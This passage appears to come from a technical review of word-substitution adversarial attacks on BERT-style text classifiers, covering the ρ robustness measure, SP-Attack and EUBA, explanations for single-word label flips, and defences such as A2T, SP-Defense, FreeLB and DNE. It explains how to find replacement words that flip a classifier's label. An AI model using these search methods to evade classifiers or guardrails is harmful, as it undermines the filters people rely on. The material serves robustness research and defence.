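| HATE | 72.6% | 71.4% | 92.1% |

Measured by ρ, BERT is less robust on SST-2 than on MR, but SP-Attack succeeds more often on MR. The order of the two datasets is the same on test sentences, although the gap almost disappears. The success rate is the more relevant measure for someone worried about a determined attacker, while ρ is more useful for judging how many different words would do damage. Blocking a short list of those words probably wouldn't help much, since an average sentence has 1,700 of them.

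The two columns for ρ differ most on MR, by more than 9 points. MR is a small dataset, and the classifier went through its training texts many times, which may have made its answers on those texts unusually stable. Test sentences give a better idea of how the classifier will handle new text.

### Limits of ρ

The most serious limitation is that ρ doesn't account for meaning or fluency. A flip counts even if the new word makes the sentence absurd or changes its correct label. On HATE, for example, putting a slur into a harmless text can make it hateful, so some of the flips that lower ρ there may be correct. This makes a lower ρ harder to interpret than a ρ of 100%, which would be good evidence of stability, although it could also come from a classifier that keeps its prediction when one word changes the correct label.

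SP-Attack's similarity limit removes only some of the doubtful cases. Counting only the share of examples that human raters said kept their label would lower the success rates to about 72% on AG News and 87% on MR. Xu and colleagues report no such ratings for SST-2 or HATE. The choice of replacement words makes a much larger difference. In Yang and colleagues' test, substituting one of five near-synonyms flipped BERT's prediction on 20% of MR texts, while SP-Attack, with 50 powerful words of any meaning, flipped 93.5%. The two BERT classifiers had similar clean accuracy, 89.6% and 87.7%. The 20% figure is more relevant for a builder who worries about innocent rewording, and the 93.5% figure for one who expects an attacker.

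ρ also depends on the task and the vocabulary. Someone who changes the dataset or retrains the classifier has to compute it again. An attacker can also use words that ρ doesn't cover, namely those that the tokenizer splits. RoBERTa has a different vocabulary, which makes its ρ only roughly comparable with BERT's.

EUBA's need for gradients rules it out for most hosted classifiers, but estimating ρ doesn't actually require them. A tester can draw pairs of a sentence and a word at random and try the word at every position. The share of pairs without a flip is an unbiased estimate of ρ. Yang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the sample size for a similar measure. To keep the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of samples *N* must satisfy

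N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 2.5 points and a 0.5% risk of exceeding it, *N* is about 4,800. On MR, that takes about 154,000 queries, compared with 12 million for EUBA on 1,000 sentences. When ρ is near 90%, the usual 95% margin of error would be less than one point. This method needs only the predicted labels and doesn't systematically overstate ρ, but it can't identify the most harmful words because most words would appear in the sample once or not at all. A tester who wants to run SP-Attack or find the words the classifier relies on too heavily still needs EUBA or a similar search.

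## Why one word can change the label

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why replacing one word can change the label. Fine-tuning may tie certain words too closely to certain labels, the replacement may be a word that rarely appears in the training texts, or the transformer architecture may make a classifier sensitive to single words. The first explanation has the strongest evidence, but it doesn't account for every case.

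### Words tied to labels

Xu and colleagues found that seven of the ten words with the highest flip capability κ on AG News concern technology. Substituting "Linux" for a single word can change the label of 49% of the sentences, compared with 9% for an average word. If the four topics are equally common and "Linux" seldom changes the label of technology items, it must change the label of nearly two thirds of the items on the other three topics. Swapping one word of a match report for "Linux" doesn't turn it into technology news, so the researchers think the classifier has probably learned a superficial correlation.

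The researchers tested each of the ten words by deleting it from 1,000 training sentences that contained it and substituting it into 1,000 that did not. On AG News, deletion barely lowered accuracy, while substitution lowered it severely. After deletion, the remaining words were enough to identify the topic, so the classifier gives these ten words more weight than it needs to. However, the classifier had trained on all these sentences and got nearly 100% of them right before the changes, so deletion might do more harm on new text.

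The strongest words also differ by task. Of the top 1,000 on AG News, 899 are nouns, while the top 1,000 on MR include 516 nouns and 330 verbs. If the cause were a general vulnerability to unusual words, the two lists would probably be more similar.

The multi-word attacks exploit correlations too, but more by removing words than by adding them. Hauser and colleagues identified the class in which each word is relatively most frequent. Of the words that TextFooler removed from AG News texts, 67% were most frequent in the text's true class, compared with 25% of the replacements. AG News has four classes, so chance would give about 25%, which means TextFooler mostly replaces evidence for the right label with neutral words. The replacements from PWWS (16%) and BAE (9%) are more typical of the wrong classes. On Yelp, with two classes, the figures for replacements from all four attacks were between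 34% and 45%, somewhat below the 50% expected by chance.

### How a dataset creates these correlations

Fine-tuning can lower the loss on the training texts by giving weight to any word that is more common in one class. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that every such single-word correlation is spurious in a task that requires understanding language. A film review containing "amazing" is usually positive, but the word also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. They therefore define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, changes the probabilities of the labels. With two classes, each label has a 50% probability whichever word is present.

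Real datasets depart from this because of how people write and collect texts. To model the bias, Gardner and colleagues imagine a collector who starts from balanced data but rejects a negative text containing "amazing" with probability *r*. For every positive text with the word that enters the dataset, only 1 − r negative ones do, so the share of positive texts among those with the word is

p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

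With no bias, *p* is 50%. If the collector rejects one in five, it is 55.6%.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. To test whether a share differs from 50%, they use the statistic

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n),

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs. For a share of 55.6%, *z* is 1.1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, and 11 after 10,000, which could not. Even a slight bias becomes a dependable cue in a large dataset.

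Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many ordinary words, including "for", "to" and "there", were detectably correlated with a label. They then gave a fine-tuned model single words as inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly correlated with it and the 50 least correlated. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group. On RTE, which has about a hundredth as much training data, the difference was 2 points, though that test used a different model. They acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

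The argument fits sentiment better than topics. "Linux" is good evidence that a news item is about technology, and a classifier should use it. The classifier goes wrong when it gives one mention more weight than the 40 or so other words in the item combined. Gardner and colleagues also concede that using a word like "amazing" makes sense if the only aim is to label ordinary reviews accurately. Relying on such words improves accuracy on unaltered test texts, because these usually come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same correlations.

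### Rare words

Most attacks replace common words with rare ones. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the words occur in the training texts and reported the medians:

| Attack | AG News, original word | AG News, replacement | Yelp, original word | Yelp, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
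| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

Rarity could cause errors. If a word occurs only 18 times in the fine-tuning data, the model has few examples from which to learn how it relates to the label. But BERT was also pretrained on billions of words, so a word that is rare in AG News may still have been common in pretraining.

BERT-Attack is the exception in the table. It succeeded on 79.4% of AG News texts in the same study, mostly with common words. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose constraints allow more damaging replacements, while the other attacks are limited to similar words and depend on those unknown to the model.

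A comparison with random synonyms gives a better idea of how much rarity matters. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) attacked a RoBERTa classifier that had 93.4% clean accuracy on long film reviews. Two of their attacks replaced randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms. One picked the synonym at random, and the other picked the synonym that changed the classifier's probability most. The table converts the paper's average log frequencies into ratios.

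| Attack | Replacements rarer by a factor of about | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 67 | 87.3% |
| Most damaging synonym | 55 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 16 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 12 | 41.0% |

The random synonyms were the rarest replacements but lowered accuracy the least, by 6 points. Choosing the most damaging synonym from the same dictionary lowered it by 52 points, although the drop in word frequency was almost the same. Synonyms of common words tend to be rare however they are chosen, so finding rare words in adversarial examples doesn't show that rarity caused the errors.

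Mozes and colleagues also limited the attacks to replacements as frequent as the original words. This weakened the attacks considerably, but it also left fewer words to choose from, so either the replacements' frequency or the smaller choice of words could explain the result.

Adversarial examples written by people depend even less on rare words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 texts in which crowd workers had replaced words to try to fool a RoBERTa classifier. The replacements were about 1.8 times rarer than the original words, compared with 12 times for TextFooler. The drop in frequency was no larger in successful attempts than in failed ones. Success was more closely related to how much the replaced words influenced the classifier, although that correlation was also weak (0.26).

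### Unfamiliar word sequences

A replacement word can be common and still create an unfamiliar phrase. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an attack changes "impressed" to "stunning" in "will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" appears 22 times in the training data, compared with 6 times for "impressed". But the two word pairs that "impressed" forms with its neighbours appear once and four times, while the pairs with "stunning" never appear.

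Lu and colleagues measured this with n-grams, sequences of *n* neighbouring words. The n-gram frequency of a text is the average number of times its n-grams occur in the training set. The team ran six attacks on three types of classifier, including BERT, with 1,000 test texts from AG News and IMDB, and compared each adversarial example with its original.

| Length of sequence | Frequency fell | Unchanged | Frequency rose |
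|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

These figures have the same weakness as the word counts, because most careless edits also break up familiar phrases. A better test in the same study used random substitutions to make two versions of each IMDB test review, one with a lower n-gram frequency and one with a higher frequency. The classifiers were less accurate on the lower-frequency versions. A convolutional network, an older design that the researchers examined more closely, was about as confident on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals. Unfamiliar sequences therefore seem to cause some errors even without a search for damaging substitutions. The results for random synonyms in the previous comparison suggest that this effect is small compared with that of a search.

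Lu and colleagues say they don't fully understand the adversarial examples in which the frequency of word pairs rose. Learned correlations could account for some of these. For example, "Linux" is not a rare word in a dataset with plenty of technology news.

### What attention makes possible

Attention lets one word affect every position in a text. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, asked how large that effect can be. They write a text of *n* tokens as a table *X* with one embedding of *d* numbers per row, and define the word sensitivity of a layer φ as

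S(X) = max ‖φ(X′) − φ(X)‖ / ‖φ(X)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers. *X′* is the same text with a vector Δ added to one embedding, and the maximum runs over all positions and over every Δ no longer than √d, the length of an embedding in their set-up. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing one word can alter the layer's output by as much as the output's own size.

In a fully connected layer with random weights, the older alternative to attention, the sensitivity to one word provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of tokens. If the text is four times as long, the upper bound on one word's effect is half as large. In an attention layer with random weights, the sensitivity provably stays above a positive constant however long the text is, provided the embedding length grows somewhat faster than the number of tokens.

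The difference comes from softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into weights. Suppose a token gives each of the 200 tokens in a text a score of 0, so that each gets a weight of 0.5%. If one word changes and its score rises to 10, its weight becomes

e^10 / (e^10 + 199) = 99.1%.

Bombari and Mondelli proved that some change to one word's embedding raises that word's score in this way for a constant share of the tokens at once. These tokens then take nearly all their information from the changed word. When they replaced softmax with a simpler function, the sensitivity seemed to fall as the text grew longer.

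The proof covers a single simplified layer with random weights. It allows Δ to be any vector up to the length limit, whether or not a real word has the resulting embedding, and it measures the change in the layer's output, not in a label. Bombari and Mondelli also tested the idea on the pretrained BERT-base. They changed the embedding of one token in a text of about 200 tokens, in a direction chosen to attract attention. The first layer's output changed heavily, and the change grew in deeper layers. This shows that training doesn't remove the effect, but the test used only one text, an embedding that didn't belong to a real word, and a model with no classification head.

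Attention can't be the whole cause, because classifiers without it do worse under attack. When Mozes and colleagues ran PWWS on the film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 10.2% for a convolutional network and from 83.1% to 1.6% for an LSTM, while RoBERTa's accuracy under attack was 41.0%. Lu and colleagues found the same ranking with PWWS on IMDB, where accuracy under attack was 34.7% for BERT and about 2% for each of the two older networks.

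### Low sensitivity on average

Another line of theory partly supports the opposite conclusion. It studies functions that take a string of zeros and ones and return 0 or 1. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of positions where changing the digit changes the answer, and its average sensitivity is the average of this number over all strings. A function that checks whether the number of ones is odd has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any digit changes the answer.

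Transformers are biased towards functions with low average sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers with random weights are heavily skewed towards low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that on long inputs a transformer can fit a sensitive function only in a sharp minimum, where small changes to its weights greatly raise the loss. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) adds that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer has some input strings for which changing any one symbol leaves the output the same. In its experiments, the bias also persisted after training.

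Lower sensitivity should help against attacks, and it tends to go with better robustness, according to the review of earlier work in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). The two lines of theory are still compatible, because Bombari and Mondelli measured the worst possible change and the other studies mostly measured an average.

A classifier can withstand almost all random word changes and still be easy to attack. Suppose one sorts news items into four topics without error, except that it labels any item containing "Linux" as "technology". With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a random replacement inserts "Linux" once in 20,000 tries, so random changes almost never cause an error. But an attacker who knows the word can change the label of every item on the other three topics by substituting it for a single word.

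A preference for low average sensitivity may even encourage such rules. Gardner and colleagues point out that a sampled dataset rarely contains two texts that differ in one word and have different labels. The data then don't show how sensitive the right label is to a one-word change, and a learner that prefers simple functions will choose one that is too simple. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes a related failure in transformers trained on strings with noise added. In 3,200 experiments, the transformers learned the right function only when it was about as simple as the best function for predicting from noisy strings. Otherwise they learned something close to the best function for noisy strings, which was simpler.

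Simple functions are often good enough for text classification. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, estimated how many separate parts of an input could each change the correct answer if altered alone. The number was lower for simple text classification than for the harder tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests. A classifier that mostly adds up the evidence from individual words can therefore score well on ordinary texts.

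This theory shows only that a trained BERT can react strongly to a change in one word while remaining stable under most changes. It doesn't predict which words, or how many, will flip the label. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* includes the caveat that its results alone have no implications for how well models handle real-world data.

### One embedding change against the gap between the logits

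A small calculation shows how one word can outweigh the rest of a text. Take a sentiment classifier and the review "The film is great". Suppose the positive logit is 3.0 higher than the negative one, which gives the positive label a probability of 95%. EUBA's rough first-order estimate works for this gap as well. Let *g* be the gradient of the gap with respect to the embedding of "great". If another word takes the place of "great", then

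new gap ≈ old gap + g · (e(new) − e(old)),

where e(new) and e(old) are the two words' embeddings. The label flips if the product is below −3.0.

Suppose each embedding has only three numbers, and let *g* be (2.0, −1.5, 1.0). All three replacements below keep the review positive, but their invented embeddings each differ from that of "great" in a different way.

| Replacement | Change in the embedding | Length of the change | Product with g | New gap | Probability of "positive" |
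|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (−0.2, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.24 | −0.65 | 2.35 | 91% |
| superb | (0.9, 1.2, 0.1) | 1.50 | 0.10 | 3.10 | 96% |
| grand | (−1.3, 0.7, 0.2) | 1.49 | −3.45 | −0.45 | 39% |

"Superb" and "grand" are about equally far from "great", but only "grand" flips the label, because its change points against the gradient. For "grand", the first number contributes −2.0 × 1.3 = −2.6, the second −1.5 × 0.7 = −1.05 and the third +0.2.

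Real embeddings have 768 numbers, so many small contributions can add up. Suppose each number changes by 0.05 and each entry of the gradient is 0.1 in size, so each contribution is 0.005 in size. If every change lowers the gap, the total is 768 × 0.005 = 3.84, enough to flip the label. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical total is about √768 × 0.005 = 0.14. No real word lines up perfectly with the gradient, but the difference between these totals helps explain why random synonyms did little harm to RoBERTa and well-chosen ones did a lot.

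The formula also connects the explanations. A learned correlation makes the gradient in many texts point towards or away from words like "Linux". Fine-tuning seldom adjusts a rare word's embedding, so its product with the gradient may be large by chance. Attention can keep the gradient for a single word large even in a long text.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily protect the classifier. If training doubled all the weights and biases in the classification head, the gap would rise from 3.0 to 6.0 and the probability from 95% to 99.8%. But the gradient would also double, and the same replacements would still flip the label. Wang and Lin note, however, that extreme probabilities can make those replacements harder for an attack to find.

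### When the label should change

A text classifier has to be somewhat sensitive to single words, because "It is always funny" and "It is never funny" differ in one word and should get opposite labels. Bombari and Mondelli treat high word sensitivity as an advantage of attention for this reason, citing the difference between "I love her much" and "I love her smile".

The strongest words on MR are mostly negatives such as "never", so some of the flips behind their high κ are correct. Deleting these words also lowered accuracy more than deleting the strongest words did on AG News, though accuracy stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. Xu and colleagues assumed for this test that deletion leaves the correct label unchanged. But deleting "never" from "never dull" reverses the meaning, so some of the apparent errors were probably correct answers.

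Still, the classifier seems to react to negatives even where they don't reverse a review's verdict. Human judges said that 93% of SP-Attack's examples on MR kept their original label, although the attack draws its replacements from the 50 strongest words. If many of those examples contained negatives, the negatives must often have been in places where they did not change the verdict on the film. But the attack selects for similarity in meaning, so a negative in a random position probably changes the correct label more often than it did in these examples.

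Gardner and colleagues derived a rough target for removing correlations between single words and labels from training data. In their method, people make small edits to existing texts and label the results afresh. If the edits to a word change the correct label half of the time, that word no longer correlates with the label in the edited texts. The proof assumes that the edits are independent, which the researchers call unrealistic for human edits.

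Results from two sets of edited texts were consistent with the target. In a collection of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word remained detectably correlated with an answer. In a set of IMDB reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many single-word correlations as the originals. Edits that always reverse the label can replace the old correlations with new ones, so a training set also needs small edits that leave the label unchanged.

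## Training a classifier to withstand substitutions

Ordinary fine-tuning computes the loss only on the original texts, so it does little to stop a classifier from giving a word like "Linux" too much weight. Training defences change the words of the training texts, the embeddings that the encoder receives, or the loss. Most of them add computation only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinarily fine-tuned one.

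### Replacing words in the training texts

The simplest defence replaces words in the training texts at random and keeps the labels. Xu and colleagues use it as a baseline, training a vanilla classifier for another 20,000 batches on the altered texts. An average word can flip the classifier's prediction for about 9% of AG News sentences, so some random replacements cause errors that training can correct. But a replacement occasionally changes the correct label too, and the classifier then learns from a wrong label.

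Training on random synonyms makes a classifier more resistant to word substitution. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) describes a method that draws new synonyms for every epoch, so the classifier trains on many versions of each text while the training set stays the same size. The method also replaces words at random in each text before the trained classifier labels it.

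Random changes rarely expose a classifier's worst weaknesses. Another common approach is to run an attack such as TextFooler on a standard classifier and add the adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, object that such a set is static, while an attack adapts its search to the classifier it targets. The retrained classifier may label all the old examples correctly and still fail on new ones.

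The ADFAR method adds a randomised copy of every original and adversarial text to the training data. In each copy it replaces about 25% of the words, starting with the rare ones, and prefers common synonyms. This suits attacks that insert rare words, though BERT-Attack mostly inserts common ones. ADFAR also trains a detector for altered texts and needs it when the classifier is in use.

### A2T: attacking the classifier as it learns

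A2T avoids a static training set by attacking the current classifier again before each epoch. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* gives the loss for a text *x* with label *y* as

L(x, y) + α × L(A(x), y),

where A(x) is the adversarial example that the attack finds and α is the weight of the second term, set to 1. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train for one epoch on the original texts.
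2. Shuffle the training set and attack one text after another. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
3. Stop when the number of adversarial examples reaches 20% of the training set, or when the texts run out.
4. Train for one epoch on the original texts and the adversarial examples together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twice more, with fresh attacks each time.

On MR, with about 8,500 training texts, that means up to 1,700 adversarial examples per epoch. Attacking more texts often gave no better results.

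In image recognition, adversarial training usually creates new adversarial examples for every batch. This is hard with text because most attacks check similarity with a second network, which takes up GPU memory that the classifier needs. A2T therefore generates adversarial examples first and trains on them afterwards. It checks similarity with DistilBERT, which needs a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder. With this check and gradient-based word ranking, A2T took about a third as long as TextFooler to attack 1,000 long film reviews.

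A2T trains the classifier against near-synonym substitutions, using replacements from counter-fitted word vectors. The variant A2T-MLM instead uses words that BERT suggests, and training with these tended to lower accuracy on unaltered text.

### SP-Defense: single words of any meaning

SP-Defense, from Xu and colleagues, trains a classifier against an attacker who can replace one word with almost any other. It alters training texts in three ways.

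**Random augmentation** replaces one randomly chosen word with a random word from the classifier's vocabulary.

**Gradient-based augmentation** looks for the most damaging replacement. It uses EUBA's estimate of the log probability of the correct label, but takes the gradient at the original word instead of at a blank marker:

v(w, i) = log p + g(i) · (e(w) − e(i))

Here *p* is the current probability of the correct label, g(i) is the gradient at position *i*, and e(i) and e(w) are the embeddings of the old and new words. The program makes the replacement with the lowest *v*.

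Suppose the classifier gives the business item "Shares in the bank fell after the report" a 90% probability of being "business", so that log *p* is −0.105. Suppose also that each embedding has two numbers: (1.0, 0.2) for "Shares", (0.3, 0.4) for "report", (−0.6, 1.5) for "Linux" and (0.2, 0.6) for "table", and that the gradient is (0.8, −0.5) at "Shares" and (0.2, −0.3) at "report".

| Replacement | Change in the embedding | Product with the gradient | v | Estimated probability of "business" |
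|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares → Linux | (−1.6, 1.3) | −1.93 | −2.035 | 13% |
| Shares → table | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.84 | −0.945 | 39% |
| report → Linux | (−0.9, 1.1) | −0.51 | −0.615 | 54% |
| report → table | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.08 | −0.185 | 83% |

The classifier trains on "Linux in the bank fell after the report", still labelled "business". If it sees such examples repeatedly, it learns to give "Linux" less weight when the rest of the text suggests a different label.

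Without the markers, one forward and one backward pass give all the gradients, whereas EUBA needs 43 of each for a typical AG News item. The estimates are rougher, but the reduced computation matters because training needs hundreds of thousands of estimates.

**Special word augmentation** covers words outside the classifier's vocabulary, such as words the tokenizer splits into pieces. For each class, the program lists the words that are much more frequent in some other class. A word qualifies if the logarithms of the two frequencies differ by more than 1, which for natural logarithms means a ratio above 2.7. For example, a word that occurs 100 times in business items is on the "business" list if it occurs 300 times in technology items, but not if it occurs 250 times there. The program then inserts a random word from the list at a random position in the text.

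Half of each batch receives gradient-based augmentation. For the other half, the program chooses at random among the original text, random augmentation and special word augmentation. If these three are equally likely, a batch of 32 has 16 texts with gradient-chosen replacements and, on average, between five and six of each other kind, so about a sixth of the texts are unaltered.

Xu and colleagues do not describe checking whether replacements preserve meaning at any of these steps. In the review "The cast is great", the most damaging replacement for "great" could well be "terrible", and the classifier would then train on "The cast is terrible" with the label "positive". This matters less for news topics, which seldom depend on one word. For sentiment, some of the gain in ρ may come from teaching the classifier to ignore words that should change its answer.

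### Hiding the words that should not matter

Developers who know which words are irrelevant to the label can hide them during training. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise how a medical study was done, for example whether it was a randomised trial. The disease or drug studied should not affect that answer, so they replaced such terms in half of the training texts with markers for their type, such as "chemical" or "disorder".

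They combined this with domain-adversarial training, in which a second classification head tries to predict the medical topic from the encoder's summary of the text. Ordinary training would adjust the encoder to help this head. Here a gradient reversal layer multiplies the head's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the topic harder to predict. The strength λ grows with the completed share *q* of training:

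λ = λ_max × (2 / (1 + e^(−10q)) − 1)

The pressure to discard topics starts at zero and reaches 46% of its maximum after a tenth of the training and 99% at the halfway point. The encoder can therefore learn the main task before the pressure becomes strong.

The approach would not work on AG News, because its labels are topics. It could suit a guardrail that has to recognise financial advice regardless of which company or product the chatbot mentions.

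### Shifting the embeddings

Finding a damaging word takes a search, but finding a damaging change to an embedding takes only a gradient. Let *X* be the table of embeddings for a text, δ a table of small shifts of the same size, and θ the classifier's parameters. Training then aims for

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ].

The inner part finds the shift that raises the loss most, within a limit ε on its total length. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower that worst-case loss. Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is impractical, so the methods below approximate it.

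*How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021) traces the technique to a 2014 method for images that took a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from 2017, starts at a random point and takes several smaller steps:

δ(t+1) = Π[ δ(t) + α × g(t) / ‖g(t)‖ ]

Here g(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, and α is the step size. If the new shift is longer than ε, the projection Π shortens it to length ε. Suppose the shift is (0.6, 0.4), the gradient is (3, 4), α = 0.5 and ε = 1. The gradient has length 5, so the step is 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), and the new shift is (0.9, 0.8). Its length is 1.20, so the projection shortens it to (0.75, 0.66).

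PGD uses *K* passes to find a shift and one more to train on it. Each backward pass could also supply the gradient for the classifier's parameters at almost no extra cost, but PGD does not use it until the end. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, put these gradients to use. For each batch, FreeLB works as follows:

1. It starts from a small random shift.
2. It computes the loss on the shifted embeddings and runs one backward pass, which gives a gradient for the parameters and one for the shift.
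3. It adds 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total and moves the shift one step, as PGD does.
4. After *K* rounds of steps 2 and 3, it updates the parameters once, using the total.

The classifier therefore learns from every shift along the way, as if the batch were *K* times larger. BERT-style models switch off random parts of the network during training, a technique called dropout. FreeLB keeps the same parts switched off for all *K* rounds, since otherwise each step would improve the shift for a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than to protect against attackers. Others later tested it as a defence.

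*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) changes where the shifts start and how far each token can move. Li and Qiu argue that a token such as "great" has a similar effect in many texts, so a random start discards useful information. They store one shift for every token in the vocabulary, start from it whenever the token appears, and update it afterwards. They also multiply each token's shift by the ratio of its length to that of the longest shift in the text, so that influential tokens move further. For example, shifts of length 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 are multiplied by 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Li and Qiu report no overhead compared with earlier methods of this kind, but for BERT the method stores 30,000 × 768, or about 23 million, extra numbers during training.

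### Why a shifted embedding need not be a word

BERT represents each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space corresponds to no token, and a gradient step can move an embedding anywhere in it. For example, a step might move the embedding for "great" slightly towards both "terrible" and "Tuesday", to a point that matches no word an attacker could type.

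An adversary that shifts embeddings is strictly stronger than one that edits text only if its allowed region contains the replacements an attacker would use. Zhu and colleagues call theirs strictly stronger because it can make changes that no text edit can, but its region may not contain those replacements. In Wang and Lin's experiments, the starting shift had a magnitude of 0.05 and was followed by five steps of 0.03. If the steps follow the formula above, the total shift is at most 0.20, so the limit of 1 never takes effect. By comparison, a replacement that changed each of an embedding's 768 numbers by only 0.05 would move it by 0.05 × √768 ≈ 1.39. Training on shifts as small as Wang and Lin's makes the classifier stable close to the original words, but an attacker's replacement may lie well outside that area.

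Li and colleagues developed FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB that searches a larger area around each word's embedding by taking more steps and allowing larger shifts. It protected BERT better than FreeLB did. The larger area contains more real words, but also more points that don't correspond to any word.

### Staying between synonyms

Two methods search only the region spanned by a word and its synonyms. This region, the convex hull, consists of all the weighted averages of their embeddings:

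e = Σ w(j) × e(j), where no weight w(j) is negative and the weights add up to 1.

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) argues for using the convex hull of a word's synonyms because it is the smallest convex region that contains them all. A ball around the original word can miss some synonyms and still include a lot of irrelevant space.

Their method, ASCC, computes the weights with a softmax, so they always add up to 1 and the search cannot leave the region. It then uses gradients to find the weights that do the most damage. An average of several synonyms is still not a word, so ASCC subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights:

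H(w) = −Σ w(j) × ln w(j)

With three candidate words, equal weights give an entropy of 1.10, weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39, and putting all the weight on one word gives zero. Penalizing entropy therefore pushes the search towards real substitutions. The training loss combines the ordinary loss on the original text with a term that grows as the predictions for the original and altered embeddings move apart. Dong and colleagues developed ASCC on networks older and smaller than BERT.

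Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), starts its search from random weights. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that add up to 1. One setting controls how evenly the distribution spreads them. Near zero, almost all the weight falls on one word, and at very high values every synonym gets about the same weight. DNE then takes several gradient steps towards more damaging mixtures and trains on the mixtures from every step.

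DNE also includes synonyms of synonyms in a word's neighbourhood. Suppose an attacker changes "film" to "movie". When classifying the text, DNE draws random mixtures around "movie" and averages the predictions. If the neighbourhood of "movie" overlaps little with that of "film", the classifier has hardly trained on it. Including synonyms of synonyms increases the overlap but slightly reduces clean accuracy. To limit this reduction, Zhou and colleagues give these words less than half the expected weight of direct synonyms.

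Both methods need a list of synonyms before training starts. Zhou and colleagues used each word's eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted by counter-fitting. The methods are most likely to protect a classifier against an attacker who uses a similar list. BERT-Attack chooses candidate substitutes based on the context of each sentence, so no fixed list can cover them all.

### Contrastive training

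Contrastive training works on the encoder's summary of the whole text and tries to give a text and its altered version similar summaries. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* does this before fine-tuning and needs no labels. Let *z* be the vector for a text, z′ the vector for its altered version, and z(k) the vectors in a queue that contains z′ and many unrelated texts. The loss is

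ℓ = −log( e^(z·z′/τ) / Σ e^(z·z(k)/τ) ),

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Suppose the exponent is 4 for the altered version and 2 and 1 for two unrelated texts. The fraction is 54.6 / 64.7, or 84%, and the loss is 0.17. If a better-chosen substitution lowers the first exponent to 1, the fraction falls to 21% and the loss rises to 1.55.

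An attack searches for such substitutions during training:

1. It computes the direction in which *z* would have to move to increase the loss.
2. It picks the word whose embedding has the largest gradient.
3. It asks BERT for likely replacements and discards those with a counter-fitted similarity below 0.5.
4. It tries the rest and keeps the one that moves *z* furthest in the chosen direction.
5. It repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds.

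The program can attack a whole batch in parallel, which makes the method practical during training. Someone with plenty of unlabelled text, such as a bank with years of chatbot replies, could train on all of it. However, any replacement that reverses the meaning trains the encoder to ignore a distinction the classifier needs, and this stage has no labels to correct the mistake.

*Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (Pan, Hang and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea during fine-tuning instead. The method shifts the model's table of word embeddings and trains with the ordinary loss plus a contrastive loss on the original and shifted versions of each example. This avoids a search for substitute words, but the shifted versions again need not correspond to any text.

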